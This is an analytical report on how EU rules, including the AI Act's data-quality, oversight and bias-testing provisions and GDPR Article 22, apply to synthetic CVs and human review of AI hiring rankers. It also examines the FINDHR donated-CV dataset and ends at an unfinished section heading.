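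The American experiment's design probably exaggerates how far people would follow bad advice. All four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and even a slight hint could break the tie. The Joint Research Centre's participants, by contrast, had visible differences to weigh and money at stake. But a popular job attracts many near-equal candidates, and a recruiter who has a minute for each of them works much as the American participants did.

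The two experiments point to different remedies. If recruiters trust software too much, employers should teach them to doubt it. But some of the European professionals overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they preferred, and more doubt could make that worse. Recruiters need some way to tell when the ranker is likely to be wrong.

### What might make overseers better

The most publicised remedy is a bias test. Some participants in the American experiment first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link, for example, a racial group with high or low status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among them and suggests that companies include such tests in hiring training. The evidence is weaker than the article implies. Taking the test first changed how job status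 affected participants' choices, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. For White and Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs, which employers are unlikely to want from training.

Explanations have a mixed record too. Wilson and colleagues review earlier studies which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the effect depends on the type of explanation and is larger for difficult tasks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Joint Research Centre showed its participants a breakdown of grades, but this didn't protect applicants either.

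Better software may make overseers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex, cites evidence that recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. If this holds more widely, a provider that improves its ranker from 85% to 95% accuracy cannot assume that recruiters will catch the same share of the remaining errors. The study also cites research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, so recruiters do not always trust AI too much.

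Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger. They succeeded plausibly because they had information of their own, such as the driver's view of the road. A recruiter who has read only the score has nothing to compare it with. Hiding the score until the recruiter has made a provisional judgement would address this, and a provider could build that feature into its software under Article 14. Neither of the two large hiring experiments tested such a design.

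The European professionals wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, recommends clear guidelines on overriding, data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test whether they work.

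### When a score is already a decision

Employers that use ranking software are already subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

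The word "solely" is difficult to interpret. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) describes an automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. On this reading, a recruiter who approves 200 rejections with one click has not been meaningfully involved in the decisions. Fully automatic rejection may be less common than such routine approval. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from Resume Builder that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

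The Court of Justice of the European Union widened Article 22 in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general answer and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would deny deciding anything and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

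*Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, cites the SCHUFA judgment as one of two in which the Court linked fairness to human intervention. The case concerned credit, but the reasoning fits hiring closely. Suppose a hotel chain's ranking software scores 300 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 30 and rejects the others unread. The score has in effect decided the outcome for those 270 people. However, SCHUFA calculated scores as an independent business, whereas a provider of ranking software often processes applications on the employer's behalf. In that case, the employer would probably be responsible for the automated decision.

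How much reliance counts as "strongly" is unclear, and the experiments show why reliance is hard to measure. An employer's logs might show that recruiters overturned only two of 1,000 recommendations, but the recruiters may have barely checked them, or the other 998 may have been right. Frequent disagreement does not prove that people are in control either, since the European professionals often rejected the software's advice and were still influenced by its bias.

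Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people are able to oversee the system, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what they did in a particular case. An employer could therefore comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR, for example if its software had excellent override functions but nobody used them.

Authorities have begun to enforce Article 22, and the fines can be large. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine.

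The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, announced on 11 November 2026 that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would concern automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI. The action will focus on automated candidate screening tools and cover two rights: the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the right of access, which entitles applicants to meaningful information about the logic involved. National authorities join voluntarily, and the action will start during 2027. Employers may therefore have to show how their recruiters use rankings before the AI Act's oversight duties begin in December 2027.

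The action could produce the first systematic evidence of what human review involves in European recruitment. It is less likely to reveal much about synthetic data, because an applicant's right of access covers their own personal data and the logic of the decision, not invented CVs in the training set.

### What an overseer needs to know about the data

Article 14 does not require anyone to review synthetic CVs. It covers the period when the ranker is in use, and the provider usually generates the CVs long before that. Any duty to have people check samples of generated data must come from elsewhere, such as the rules on data quality or a technical standard.

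Overseers still can't judge when to trust a ranker without knowing what data its provider tested it on. Suppose a provider states in its instructions for use that its ranker agrees with experts on 94% of nurses' CVs. A recruiter who sees a score of 38 for a nurse trained in Syria has no particular reason to question it. But all 1,000 test CVs described people with EU diplomas, so the 94% doesn't measure how well the ranker scores applicants like this one, and a recruiter who knew that would read the CV.

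A list of what the test data left out would therefore be more useful than a general warning that the system can make mistakes. It could give recruiters some of the guidance that the European professionals asked for, such as to ignore the score and read the application if the candidate has a foreign diploma, a career break of more than two years or a CV translated from another language. The software could also flag these applications itself, which might work better than a note in the manual, since the general warning about discrimination had little effect on people in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

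Synthetic test data should make such a list easier to write. A provider that builds CVs from templates chooses each diploma and career break, so it can count them exactly. If a language model writes the CVs, the provider has to classify them afterwards and may miss gaps it didn't think to look for. Article 13 does not clearly require the provider to give employers either list.

### Testing overseers with invented applications

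A provider or employer could also use synthetic applications to test whether overseers catch errors, by planting invented CVs in a recruiter's queue with scores it knows to be wrong. Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

A test might use 200 synthetic applications for a forklift driver's job that requires a valid licence. The recruiter sees the ranking software's correct recommendations for 160 of them. The tester has reversed the other 40, so that some licensed drivers appear near the bottom and some people without a licence near the top. If the recruiter corrects 26 of the 40 errors, the catch rate is 65%. The tester must also count the correct recommendations the recruiter overturns, because someone who rejects all the software's advice would catch every error. Overturning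 8 of the 160 would be a false override rate of 5%.

A comparison group should judge the same CVs without any scores. If its recruiters classify 38 of the 40 correctly, the task is easy, and most of the 14 misses by the recruiter who saw the scores are probably due to the misleading advice. If they get only 27 right, the CVs are hard to judge. Forty planted errors give only a fairly rough estimate for one recruiter, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either side of 65%, so testing more recruiters would help.

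The tester can also check whether recruiters override the system selectively. Half of the wrongly rejected drivers could have German names and half Turkish ones, with otherwise identical CVs. If recruiters reverse the rejections of 80% of the drivers with German names but only 50% of those with Turkish names, their oversight introduces new discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest this is a real possibility.

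Wilson and colleagues already used many of the techniques needed to test human oversight directly. ChatGPT-4o wrote eight work histories for each of 16 occupations, 40 people rated how qualified the candidates seemed, and the researchers kept the four most evenly matched histories for each job. They also removed employment dates after finding that raters used them to judge quality. The unqualified fifth candidate served as an attention check, and the AI never recommended that person. The researchers still discarded 345 of 2,300 decisions (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. A direct test of oversight would also need to have the AI recommend the unqualified candidate and see which participants object.

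Such tests are limited because they use errors with a clear right answer, such as a missing licence, whereas many real errors concern judgements on which experts disagree. People also tend to miss rare problems more often than common ones, so a test in which a fifth of the recommendations are wrong may overstate how well recruiters catch errors when they normally see one in a hundred. Planting fake applications in a live queue would be more realistic than a training exercise, but the employer would have to remove them before anyone spent time arranging interviews.

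An outsider could audit this kind of test fairly easily, because the provider can hand over all 200 invented CVs with the planted errors and the answers. An authority could check the answers against the stated job requirements and repeat the test with other recruiters. An employer could do the same with its own staff before buying the system.

The Parliament Magazine article called for the Act to make tests of human oversight compulsory, but the final text does not require them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, which a provider could write without observing any recruiters. The provider would then have little evidence that anyone can oversee the system "effectively", as Article 14 requires.

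## The rules on data quality and on bias testing with sensitive data

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality standards for the data behind a high-risk system. It has no separate rules for synthetic data, so providers must apply wording that suits collected records to synthetic CVs. Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026, allows companies to look for bias using real data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive traits, but only if alternatives such as synthetic data would not work. Synthetic CVs reveal some kinds of bias well and others hardly at all, so whether they would work depends on the kind of bias.

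### The origin of data that nobody collected

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, a copy of the article that marks the July changes, lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover. One is how the provider collected the data and where they originated. A provider that invented its CVs still has to answer. As in the technical documentation, the origin is presumably the generator and any real records behind it. For personal data, the provider must also state why somebody first collected them. A recruitment agency's applicants sent their details to get a job, not to help build a generator, and the GDPR determines whether the agency may reuse them.

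The origin of synthetic data is especially hard to document when a language model generates it. If a prompt asks for a profile of a welder in Gdańsk with ten years' experience, the model may add a technical school, two shipyards and an interest in fishing, and nobody can trace those details to a source. Article 10 doesn't specify whether naming the model is enough to document their origin.

The provider's practices must also cover its assumptions, in particular about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A provider using real applications might assume that the people an employer hired were suitable. Synthetic CVs consist almost entirely of assumptions. If a template lets people finish their training only between the ages of 18 and 24, nobody in the dataset retrains at 40. An outsider can find that rule by reading the code. When a language model writes the CVs, there are no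 such rules to read, but the provider can uncover some of the model's tendencies by counting. For example, it could request CVs for 5,000 welders without mentioning sex and see how many have women's names.

Punzi and colleagues ask providers of recruitment systems which candidate features they assume will predict job performance. They suggest ablation tests as one form of evidence, in which the tester removes part of a CV and observes how the score changes. If deleting a mention of fishing from a welder's CV lowers the score, the ranker relies on something that was never meant to represent skill.

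Providers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data. A generator can write 100,000 CVs overnight, but if 90,000 of them only reword the other 10,000, the extra ones add little to the ranker's training, so a provider that reports only the total has not assessed suitability.

### Representative, correct and local

Under Article 10(3), datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the word "sufficiently" as an attempt by the European Parliament to narrow the duty. The article sets no threshold, but a draft European standard on datasets may help.

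To show that synthetic CVs are representative, a provider needs information about real applicants, and totals for individual traits can mislead. Suppose that among 1,000 real applicants, 300 are over 50 and 400 have degrees, but only 60 of those over 50 have degrees. A generator that picks age and education independently will match both totals but produce about 120 older graduates, twice the real number. A ranking system tested on these CVs would be tested on too few older applicants without degrees. An auditor who checked age and education separately would miss this.

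A representative test set can also contain too few people from a group to measure how the ranker treats them. If 95% of applicants for electricians' jobs are men, a realistic set of 200 CVs contains only about ten women. Article 10(3) allows a provider to meet the requirements through a combination of datasets, so it could use a realistic set to measure accuracy and a balanced one to look for bias.

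Errors are harder to define in a CV that describes nobody. A real CV is wrong if it lists a job the applicant never held, but an invented one can only contradict itself or known facts, for example if a nurse qualifies before starting her training or joins a company that had closed years earlier. Labels can also be wrong, and those errors matter more because the ranker learns from them. Real applicants misspell words and mix up dates, so a provider that removes every such mistake gets cleaner but less representative data. It would do better to add realistic mistakes and record where they are, so that an auditor can distinguish them from faults in the generator.

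Article 10(4) requires datasets to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A ranker for German hospitals needs CVs with German nursing qualifications, not translated American résumés. The Act defines the intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials, so a company that publicly advertises its ranker for "every job in Europe" must meet a much higher standard than one that advertises it for hospitals in Bavaria.

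The duty to examine data for bias applies to the CVs and their labels as well as to the finished ranker. According to *It's complicated* (2025), Article 10(2)(g), on measures against bias, seems to draw on research into unfair outputs but targets input data. If a labelling model marked 60% of the men's CVs as suitable and 45% of the women's, the provider would have to examine why before training anything. The Act stresses cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That would happen if a provider built its next generator from applications its current ranker had shortlisted, because the ranker's past rejections would shape the new CVs.

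Generators can also remove bias, and *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes methods that constrain them to produce fair data from unfair records. But someone has to decide what "fair" means, and the usual definitions often conflict. For example, a provider could label equal shares of men and women as suitable, or apply one standard to everyone and accept unequal shares. That choice is one of the assumptions that Article 10 requires the provider to formulate, and an auditor needs to know it to test the result.

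### Systems that only prompt a bought model

Under Article 10(6), the data requirements apply only to the testing datasets if a system's development does not use techniques involving the training of AI models. This exception clearly covers systems that apply hand-written rules. It is less clear whether it also covers a system whose provider buys access to a language model and only instructs it to score CVs.

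Punzi and colleagues appear to assume that Article 10 covers only testing data when a provider uses a bought model without further training, since their toolkit is for a recruitment system of this kind and its Article 10 questions concern only that data. This reading is practical, because the provider trains nothing and can't inspect or correct the model's training text. The opposing argument is that a system built on a language model plainly uses a trained model, and that Article 10(1) covers systems which "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". If Article 10(1) doesn't cover prompting a bought model, the data that shaped most of the ranker's judgements fall outside Article 10 altogether. The separate chapter on general-purpose models requires documentation but does not require training data to represent job applicants.

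The lenient reading is probably better, because Article 10(6) refers to the development of the high-risk system, and the provider develops the system only by writing instructions. Nothing binding settles the point, but the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and those could settle it.

On the lenient reading, synthetic CVs used for testing would be the main data that Article 10 regulates in such a system. Article 10 would not cover data used only to choose the system's instructions. For example, a provider might try 40 instructions on 500 synthetic CVs and keep the one that gives the best ranking, without using those CVs to train a model or test the finished system. If the provider then reuses them as the test set, the reported accuracy will be too high, because it chose the instruction that suited those CVs. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation",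 so an authority could reject the result.

The relief ends if the provider fine-tunes the model (trains it further on examples). A provider that fine-tunes on 2,000 synthetic CVs has to meet the data requirements for all of them. If it only pastes 20 of those CVs into the model's instructions as examples, it probably does not have to meet the requirements for them, because the model does not change.

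### Six conditions for using real sensitive data

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider with an ordinary legal basis can check whether its ranker disadvantages women or people over 50 without relying on Article 4a. Tests for bias by ethnicity, disability, religion or sexual orientation need special permission.

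A ranker that never sees protected characteristics such as ethnicity can still discriminate through a proxy, meaning data that correlates with them. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a home address in a city where ethnic minorities live in particular suburbs. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that providers can hardly detect such effects without knowing people's protected characteristics, and that the GDPR contained no specific EU-wide exemption for using this data to detect them.

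Article 4a provides one. The provider of a high-risk system may process special categories of data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data
- only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the provider controls and documents that access
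- no other party receives the data or gains access to them
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier
- its GDPR records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data could not achieve the aim

*My Kind of Woman* (2024), which discusses the identical condition in the old Article 10(5), concludes that providers should try synthetic or anonymised data before using sensitive data. The condition does not expressly require an attempt, but a provider that had never tried synthetic CVs would struggle to explain convincingly why they could not work.

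The provider's explanation could help an auditor, especially if it named the suspected bias, described the synthetic test and showed what the test missed. However, the explanation belongs in the records that the GDPR requires, and Article 4a doesn't require the provider to copy it into the technical documentation. An employer or applicant would have no general right to read it.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* argues that outsiders could still test the explanation after the fact. In its hypothetical case, researchers show that a government agency's recruitment system broke the law by collecting sensitive data, because census and archive data would have been enough to correct the bias. This is possible in principle, but the provider must keep the real data from other parties and later delete them. The researchers could therefore show what can be learned from the census, but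 could not repeat the original test. These privacy safeguards make bias tests on real people's data harder to audit than tests on synthetic data.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, discussing the draft law, warns that leaving such requirements to providers' discretion invites self-serving and inconsistent interpretations, at the expense of data protection. Providers may also be too cautious about using sensitive data. One could swap the names on some synthetic CVs, find no difference in the results and declare that it has looked for bias. This would avoid the legal risk of handling ethnicity data, but it would miss more complicated forms of bias.

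### Employers, other systems and the starting date

The old Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to test for bias. Article 4a(2) extends this permission to the employers that use those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias they are looking for must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a(2) does not require anyone to test for bias, but Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it.

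Including employers is an improvement for hiring. A software company seldom knows the ethnicity of the people its ranker scores, and an employer that has this data may not pass it on. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* described a similar problem in 2021 with the proposed exemption, which gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data for providers. An employer can now run the test itself and tell the provider only the result, for instance that the ranker shortlisted 26% of one group and 18% of another. The extension may also cover the generator, if it is an AI system, so its maker could check whether it gives invented minority applicants worse careers.

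Article 4a already applies, although the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The Omnibus inserted it on 27 July 2026 into Chapter I, whose rules have applied since February 2025. The reason, according to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, is that providers should be able to find and correct bias while they prepare for the later duties. Article 10(5) never took effect, because the Omnibus deleted it six days before it was due to start on 2 August 2026.

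### What the data protection authorities wanted

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was looser. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, responded to that proposal. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The two bodies supported the extension in principle. They accepted that using sensitive data creates risks, but reasoned that undetected bias could harm more people once a system is on the market. They also acknowledged that no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one.

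The EDPB and EDPS objected mainly to one word. The Commission would have allowed processing that was "necessary", whereas Article 10(5) had required it to be "strictly necessary", and they wanted the stricter test for everyone. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, both the Council and the Parliament raised the standard, and the final text requires strict necessity throughout.

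The authorities got less of what they wanted on scope. They asked the legislators to limit the use of sensitive data outside high-risk systems to cases where the bias posed a sufficiently serious risk. The final text lists the kinds of harm that count but sets no threshold of seriousness. They also asked for examples, and the legislators added one about tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. The authorities had also complained in their opinion that the proposal left unclear whether companies had to test for bias or were merely allowed to, which the sentence ruling out an obligation resolves.

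The opinion also says that data protection authorities would be primarily responsible for supervising the use of personal data under Article 4a. A market surveillance authority might therefore examine a ranker's synthetic CVs while a data protection authority examines the provider's reasons for not relying on them. Each would need the other's file to judge whether the synthetic data had been good enough.

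### The circularity problem

The condition that favours synthetic data can be circular, because a provider may need sensitive data to make the synthetic data that are supposed to replace them. To discover how a ranker treats members of an ethnic minority, the provider needs CVs that show how ethnicity relates to schools, jobs, addresses and career breaks. A generator can reproduce those relationships only if somebody has measured them among real people. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) makes the more general point that fairness tests need datasets linking demographic information to the features a model uses, and that such datasets are often unavailable.

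Fitting a generator to real ethnicity data also raises a legal problem, because it is itself processing of special categories of data. The provider would have to show that no other data would suffice before it was allowed to build the synthetic alternative. It could instead ask people for explicit consent, a separate exception in the GDPR, but volunteers may not resemble job applicants.

A provider can have a language model write CVs for Moroccan-Dutch accountants without supplying any data of its own, but it still needs sensitive data to check them. The model learned its associations, including stereotypes, from text about real people. If it gives a third of the Moroccan-Dutch accountants a period of unemployment, the provider can't tell whether that is accurate without comparing it to real data.

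The best reply to the circularity argument is that many tests do not need realistic groups. In a paired test, two applications differ only in the name or a similar signal, so the result does not depend on how many accountants called Youssef have been unemployed. The tester needs to know which names recruiters associate with which group, but not any applicant's ethnicity. A provider would therefore struggle to show that sensitive data was strictly necessary to test for this kind of bias.

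### What each kind of test can find

Paired tests are good at finding direct discrimination, in which a person fares worse because of a protected trait. They are much weaker at finding indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group without sufficient justification.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for warehouse jobs, 200 of them from an ethnic minority. Of the minority applicants, 60% live in the city's outer districts, compared with 20% of the others. The ranker has learned to give higher scores to applicants with shorter commutes, and it shortlists 10% of applicants from the outer districts and 30% from elsewhere. It therefore shortlists 36 of the 200 minority applicants (18%) and 208 of the other 800 (26%). If the provider changes the names on any of these CVs, the scores stay the same, so the test does not detect the gap between the two groups.

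The provider could find the problem without sensitive data on applicants' ethnicity if it also varied the address. That would show how much an address in the outer districts disadvantages an applicant, and a census might show which ethnic groups live there. Together, these figures would reveal the gap. But the tester must first suspect that the address matters, and the method works only where suitable statistics exist. France's census doesn't record ethnicity, and no census describes how ethnicity relates to internships, voluntary work or the wording of a CV.

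| Possible bias | Paired synthetic CVs | Real applications with recorded ethnicity or disability |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker marks down certain names | Reveal it and isolate the cause | May reveal a gap, but not the cause |
| The ranker marks down districts where many minority applicants live | Reveal it only if the tester varies the address and knows who lives there | Reveal the gap even if nobody suspected the address |
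| The ranker misjudges CVs that follow another country's conventions | Reveal it only if the tester can imitate those conventions | Reveal it if experts have judged the same applications |
| The ranker disadvantages a very small group, such as deaf applicants over 55 | Can reveal it, since the tester can make as many CVs as needed | Often miss it, because there are too few applicants |

Real data also have limits. A gap of eight percentage points doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. Applicants may decline to state their ethnicity, and those who state it may differ from those who don't. A sensible provider would use paired tests first and use real data only for biases those tests cannot detect. It could then record a specific reason for using real data, which is more persuasive than a general statement that synthetic data are unrealistic.

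Synthetic data can also show whether a bias test works. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a framework called Bias on Demand, which generates data with chosen biases built in, so the tester knows what the test should find. A provider could create 10,000 CVs in which disabled applicants are 20% less likely than equally qualified non-disabled applicants to be labelled "suitable", then see whether its usual test detects the difference. An auditor could do the same with a bias the provider doesn't know about. Detecting the bias would show that the test can find it, but not that real applications contain it.

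### Whether synthetic data are enough

At a 2025 conference in Dublin, Noemie Weinbaum, a lawyer at the HR software company UKG, said that tools built on synthetic data alone were unlikely to meet the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be robust. Andrews quotes Weinbaum in *Transparency, good data and documentation*: "it's a great hope, but in real life, it is not working".

This is one practitioner's experience, reported without test results. Language models have improved a good deal since 2025, so their CVs may now be more convincing. The doubt is still reasonable, because more CVs from the same generator won't test how a ranker handles oddities the generator never produces, such as a photographed CV or a qualification that no longer exists.

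Weinbaum objects to using synthetic data alone, but Article 10 allows providers to combine it with real data. A provider could train its ranker on 10,000 invented CVs and test it on 500 real ones from consenting applicants. If accuracy fell from 94% on synthetic CVs to 81% on the real ones, the provider would know roughly how far to trust its other synthetic tests. Without real applications for comparison, neither the provider nor an auditor could tell whether the 94% accuracy would carry over to real CVs.

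## Synthetic CVs modelled on donated CVs

*Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes how researchers in Barcelona turned donated CVs into 1,730 synthetic ones. Unlike most providers, they had real CVs, along with their owners' ethnicity, religion and other sensitive characteristics, to compare with the synthetic ones. They hope the synthetic CVs will become a standard benchmark for detecting discrimination in ranking software before employers use it. The pipeline is unusually well documented, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the project's ethics protocol requires the researchers to destroy the donated CVs.

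The dataset comes from FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), a project on discrimination in hiring software. The EU funded the project from November 2022 to October 2025, with Swiss support. AlgorithmWatch CH, one of the partners, says the others include universities, the recruitment company Randstad and the European trade union confederation.

### How people donated their CVs

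*Data Donation* (Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo, 2025) describes the donation campaign, which ran from June 2023 to May 2024. Adults who were working or looking for work in the European Economic Area or Switzerland could take part. Participants consented to the use of their CVs and their answers to demographic questions, and removed their names, contact details and photographs. The researchers asked them to submit only a CV they would be happy to post online.

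An optional questionnaire covered age, gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion and disability. It asked donors whether other people perceived them as "foreign" or not "white", and separately whether they belonged to an ethnic minority. Perception matters because a recruiter can discriminate based on a mistaken guess. Since the form collected no names, donors who wanted to withdraw had to quote the time of their submission. A university ethics board approved the campaign after two rounds of revisions.

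The campaign produced 1,139 complete submissions containing 1,211 CVs. Half the donors were women, 20% belonged to an ethnic minority, 17% were LGBTQ+ and 7% had a disability. Saldivar and colleagues consider the donors reasonably representative of Europe's active population, though not of its occupations. That is generous, since 69% of the CVs were in Spanish. Despite its gender balance, the sample may contain little information about careers in countries such as Poland.

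The donors also selected themselves. The campaign's social media posts began by asking readers whether they worried about discrimination when looking for a job, which probably attracted people who did. This appeal helped the researchers reach minorities, but the donors' careers may differ from those of people who ignored it.

### From donations to synthetic CVs

The researchers removed any remaining personal details by hand, translated the CVs into English automatically and used a commercial service to extract education, work experience and skills. A person then corrected the results. Excluding duplicates, incomplete CVs, unsupported formats and very long documents left 948 CVs.

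To protect donors, the researchers split this information into three tables:

- careers and demographic answers, without the names of employers or universities
- employers, universities and skills, without demographic answers
- employers and universities found among donors with a given characteristic, provided at least five CVs in that sector shared it

The user specifies a job sector, years of experience and a demographic attribute, for example women in sales with less than five years' experience. The generator continues only if at least 20 donated CVs match. It estimates how many degrees, jobs and skills such people usually list, picks degrees and jobs from the matching CVs, and inserts employers and universities from people with similar characteristics. It then adds skills that often accompany those degrees and jobs. Rules keep the dates in order and block combinations that match or nearly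 match a real donor's.

The finished CVs are largely recombinations of translated entries that real people wrote, because no language model writes the text. A language model called Sentence-BERT does compare pieces of text, for instance to find employers that suit a particular job.

The generator produced 2,218 CVs. A research assistant rated each one for coherence, and the team discarded 488 (22%) that scored below four out of five. This filter could matter for fairness because it excluded highly divergent careers, such as a chief executive who later became an accounting assistant, which Saldivar and colleagues accept are possible. Such careers may well be more common among migrants whose qualifications employers don't recognise, or people returning to work after an illness. If so, the filter removed some of the careers that a ranker is most likely to misjudge.

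### Which groups the dataset represents

Each synthetic CV represents one demographic attribute. The table shows how many CVs the team generated for each attribute and how closely the mix of groups matches that in the donated CVs. The Jensen-Shannon score measures the difference between the two mixes, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Attribute | Synthetic CVs | Who they represent | Jensen-Shannon score |
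|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 270 | Half women, half men | 0.01 |
| Ethnic minority | 297 | Half minority | 0.04 |
| Age | 180 | Mostly 40 or younger | 0.14 |
| Perceived as foreign | 301 | 12% perceived as foreign | 0.20 |
| LGBTQ+ | 242 | 6% LGBTQ+ | 0.25 |
| Religion or disability | The remaining 440 | Only Christians and people without disabilities | None reported |

No synthetic CV represents, say, a woman from an ethnic minority, although the project's name includes the word "intersectional". To protect small groups from identification, the generator requires at least 20 matching real CVs, but this rule also excludes those groups from the discrimination test. The 84 donors with disabilities, for example, worked in different sectors and had different amounts of experience, so too few of their CVs matched.

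The dataset covers only six sectors, mostly office work, and has no CVs for cleaners, carers or builders. It contains just 20 CVs with 10 to 14 years' experience. Saldivar and colleagues acknowledge that the generator reproduces any bias in the donated CVs, and suggest that others repeat their method for a different workforce. Repeating it would be slow, because the donation campaign alone took a year.

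### How well the synthetic CVs match the donations

Job sector scored 0.12 and years of experience 0.22. These scores don't support Saldivar and colleagues' conclusion that the synthetic CVs are likely to be as useful as the real ones for studying bias, because every variable they compared is one that the user specifies when generating a CV. A score of 0.01 for gender shows that the team made about the right number of women's CVs, not that those CVs resemble real women's careers. The team also didn't set a failing score in advance.

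In a second comparison, 300 online workers each looked at five real and five synthetic CVs and could not tell them apart. They were reportedly right 53% of the time, but the published breakdown implies slightly less than half, since they recognised 52% of the real CVs and mistook 55% of the synthetic ones for real. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

For 88% of the synthetic CVs, at least one worker thought the CV was real. Three people guessing at random would produce nearly the same result, 87.5%. The workers were not recruiters, and they typically spent about 40 seconds on each CV. They could notice an absurd career, but could not tell whether the synthetic CVs gave minority engineers the right mix of employers.

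Neither comparison used a ranking system. The team could have tested whether the dataset suits its intended purpose by running several ranking systems on both sets of CVs and checking whether the gaps between groups were similar.

### What an outsider can check

| Step | What an outsider can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | The published questions and consent procedure | Donors' answers, and whether the team followed the procedure |
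| Extraction | The description of the method | The translations and manual corrections |
| Generation | The published rules, which are detailed enough to build a similar generator | Whether those rules produced these 1,730 CVs |
| Filtering | The coherence of the CVs that passed | The reasons for rejecting the other 488 |
| Comparison | The counts of synthetic CVs | The counts of donated CVs |

Destroying the donated CVs protects privacy, and donors might not have taken part without strong safeguards. But the team could still have made the work easier to audit. An independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement could have rerun the generator and the comparisons before the team destroyed the CVs, then published a signed result. The team could also release the 488 rejected CVs with their ratings, since those CVs are also synthetic.

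Access is another obstacle. The licence is free, but only researchers at established academic institutions in the EU can obtain the synthetic CVs. Saldivar and colleagues expect industry to benefit from the benchmark, but neither a company that sells ranking software nor a market surveillance authority obviously qualifies for access. An authority could demand the synthetic CVs from a provider that had used them, but the provider could not hand over the donated CVs because it never had them.

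FINDHR's other tools are partly open. The project has published code for generating CVs in tourism, education and the arts, sectors missing from the main dataset. *Synthetic data for recruitment* (Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) provides another of the project's datasets, built with a causal model, but users must log in to get it.

The Spanish job board InfoJobs tried the project's methods on its own service. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025) reports that InfoJobs built a dashboard that monitors discrimination across job categories and a version of its ranking algorithm with fairness adjustments. At the same event, Gatzioura recommended testing with synthetic CVs before launch and monitoring with real data afterwards, because a system may behave differently in another region or sector.

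### A paired test with 100 CVs

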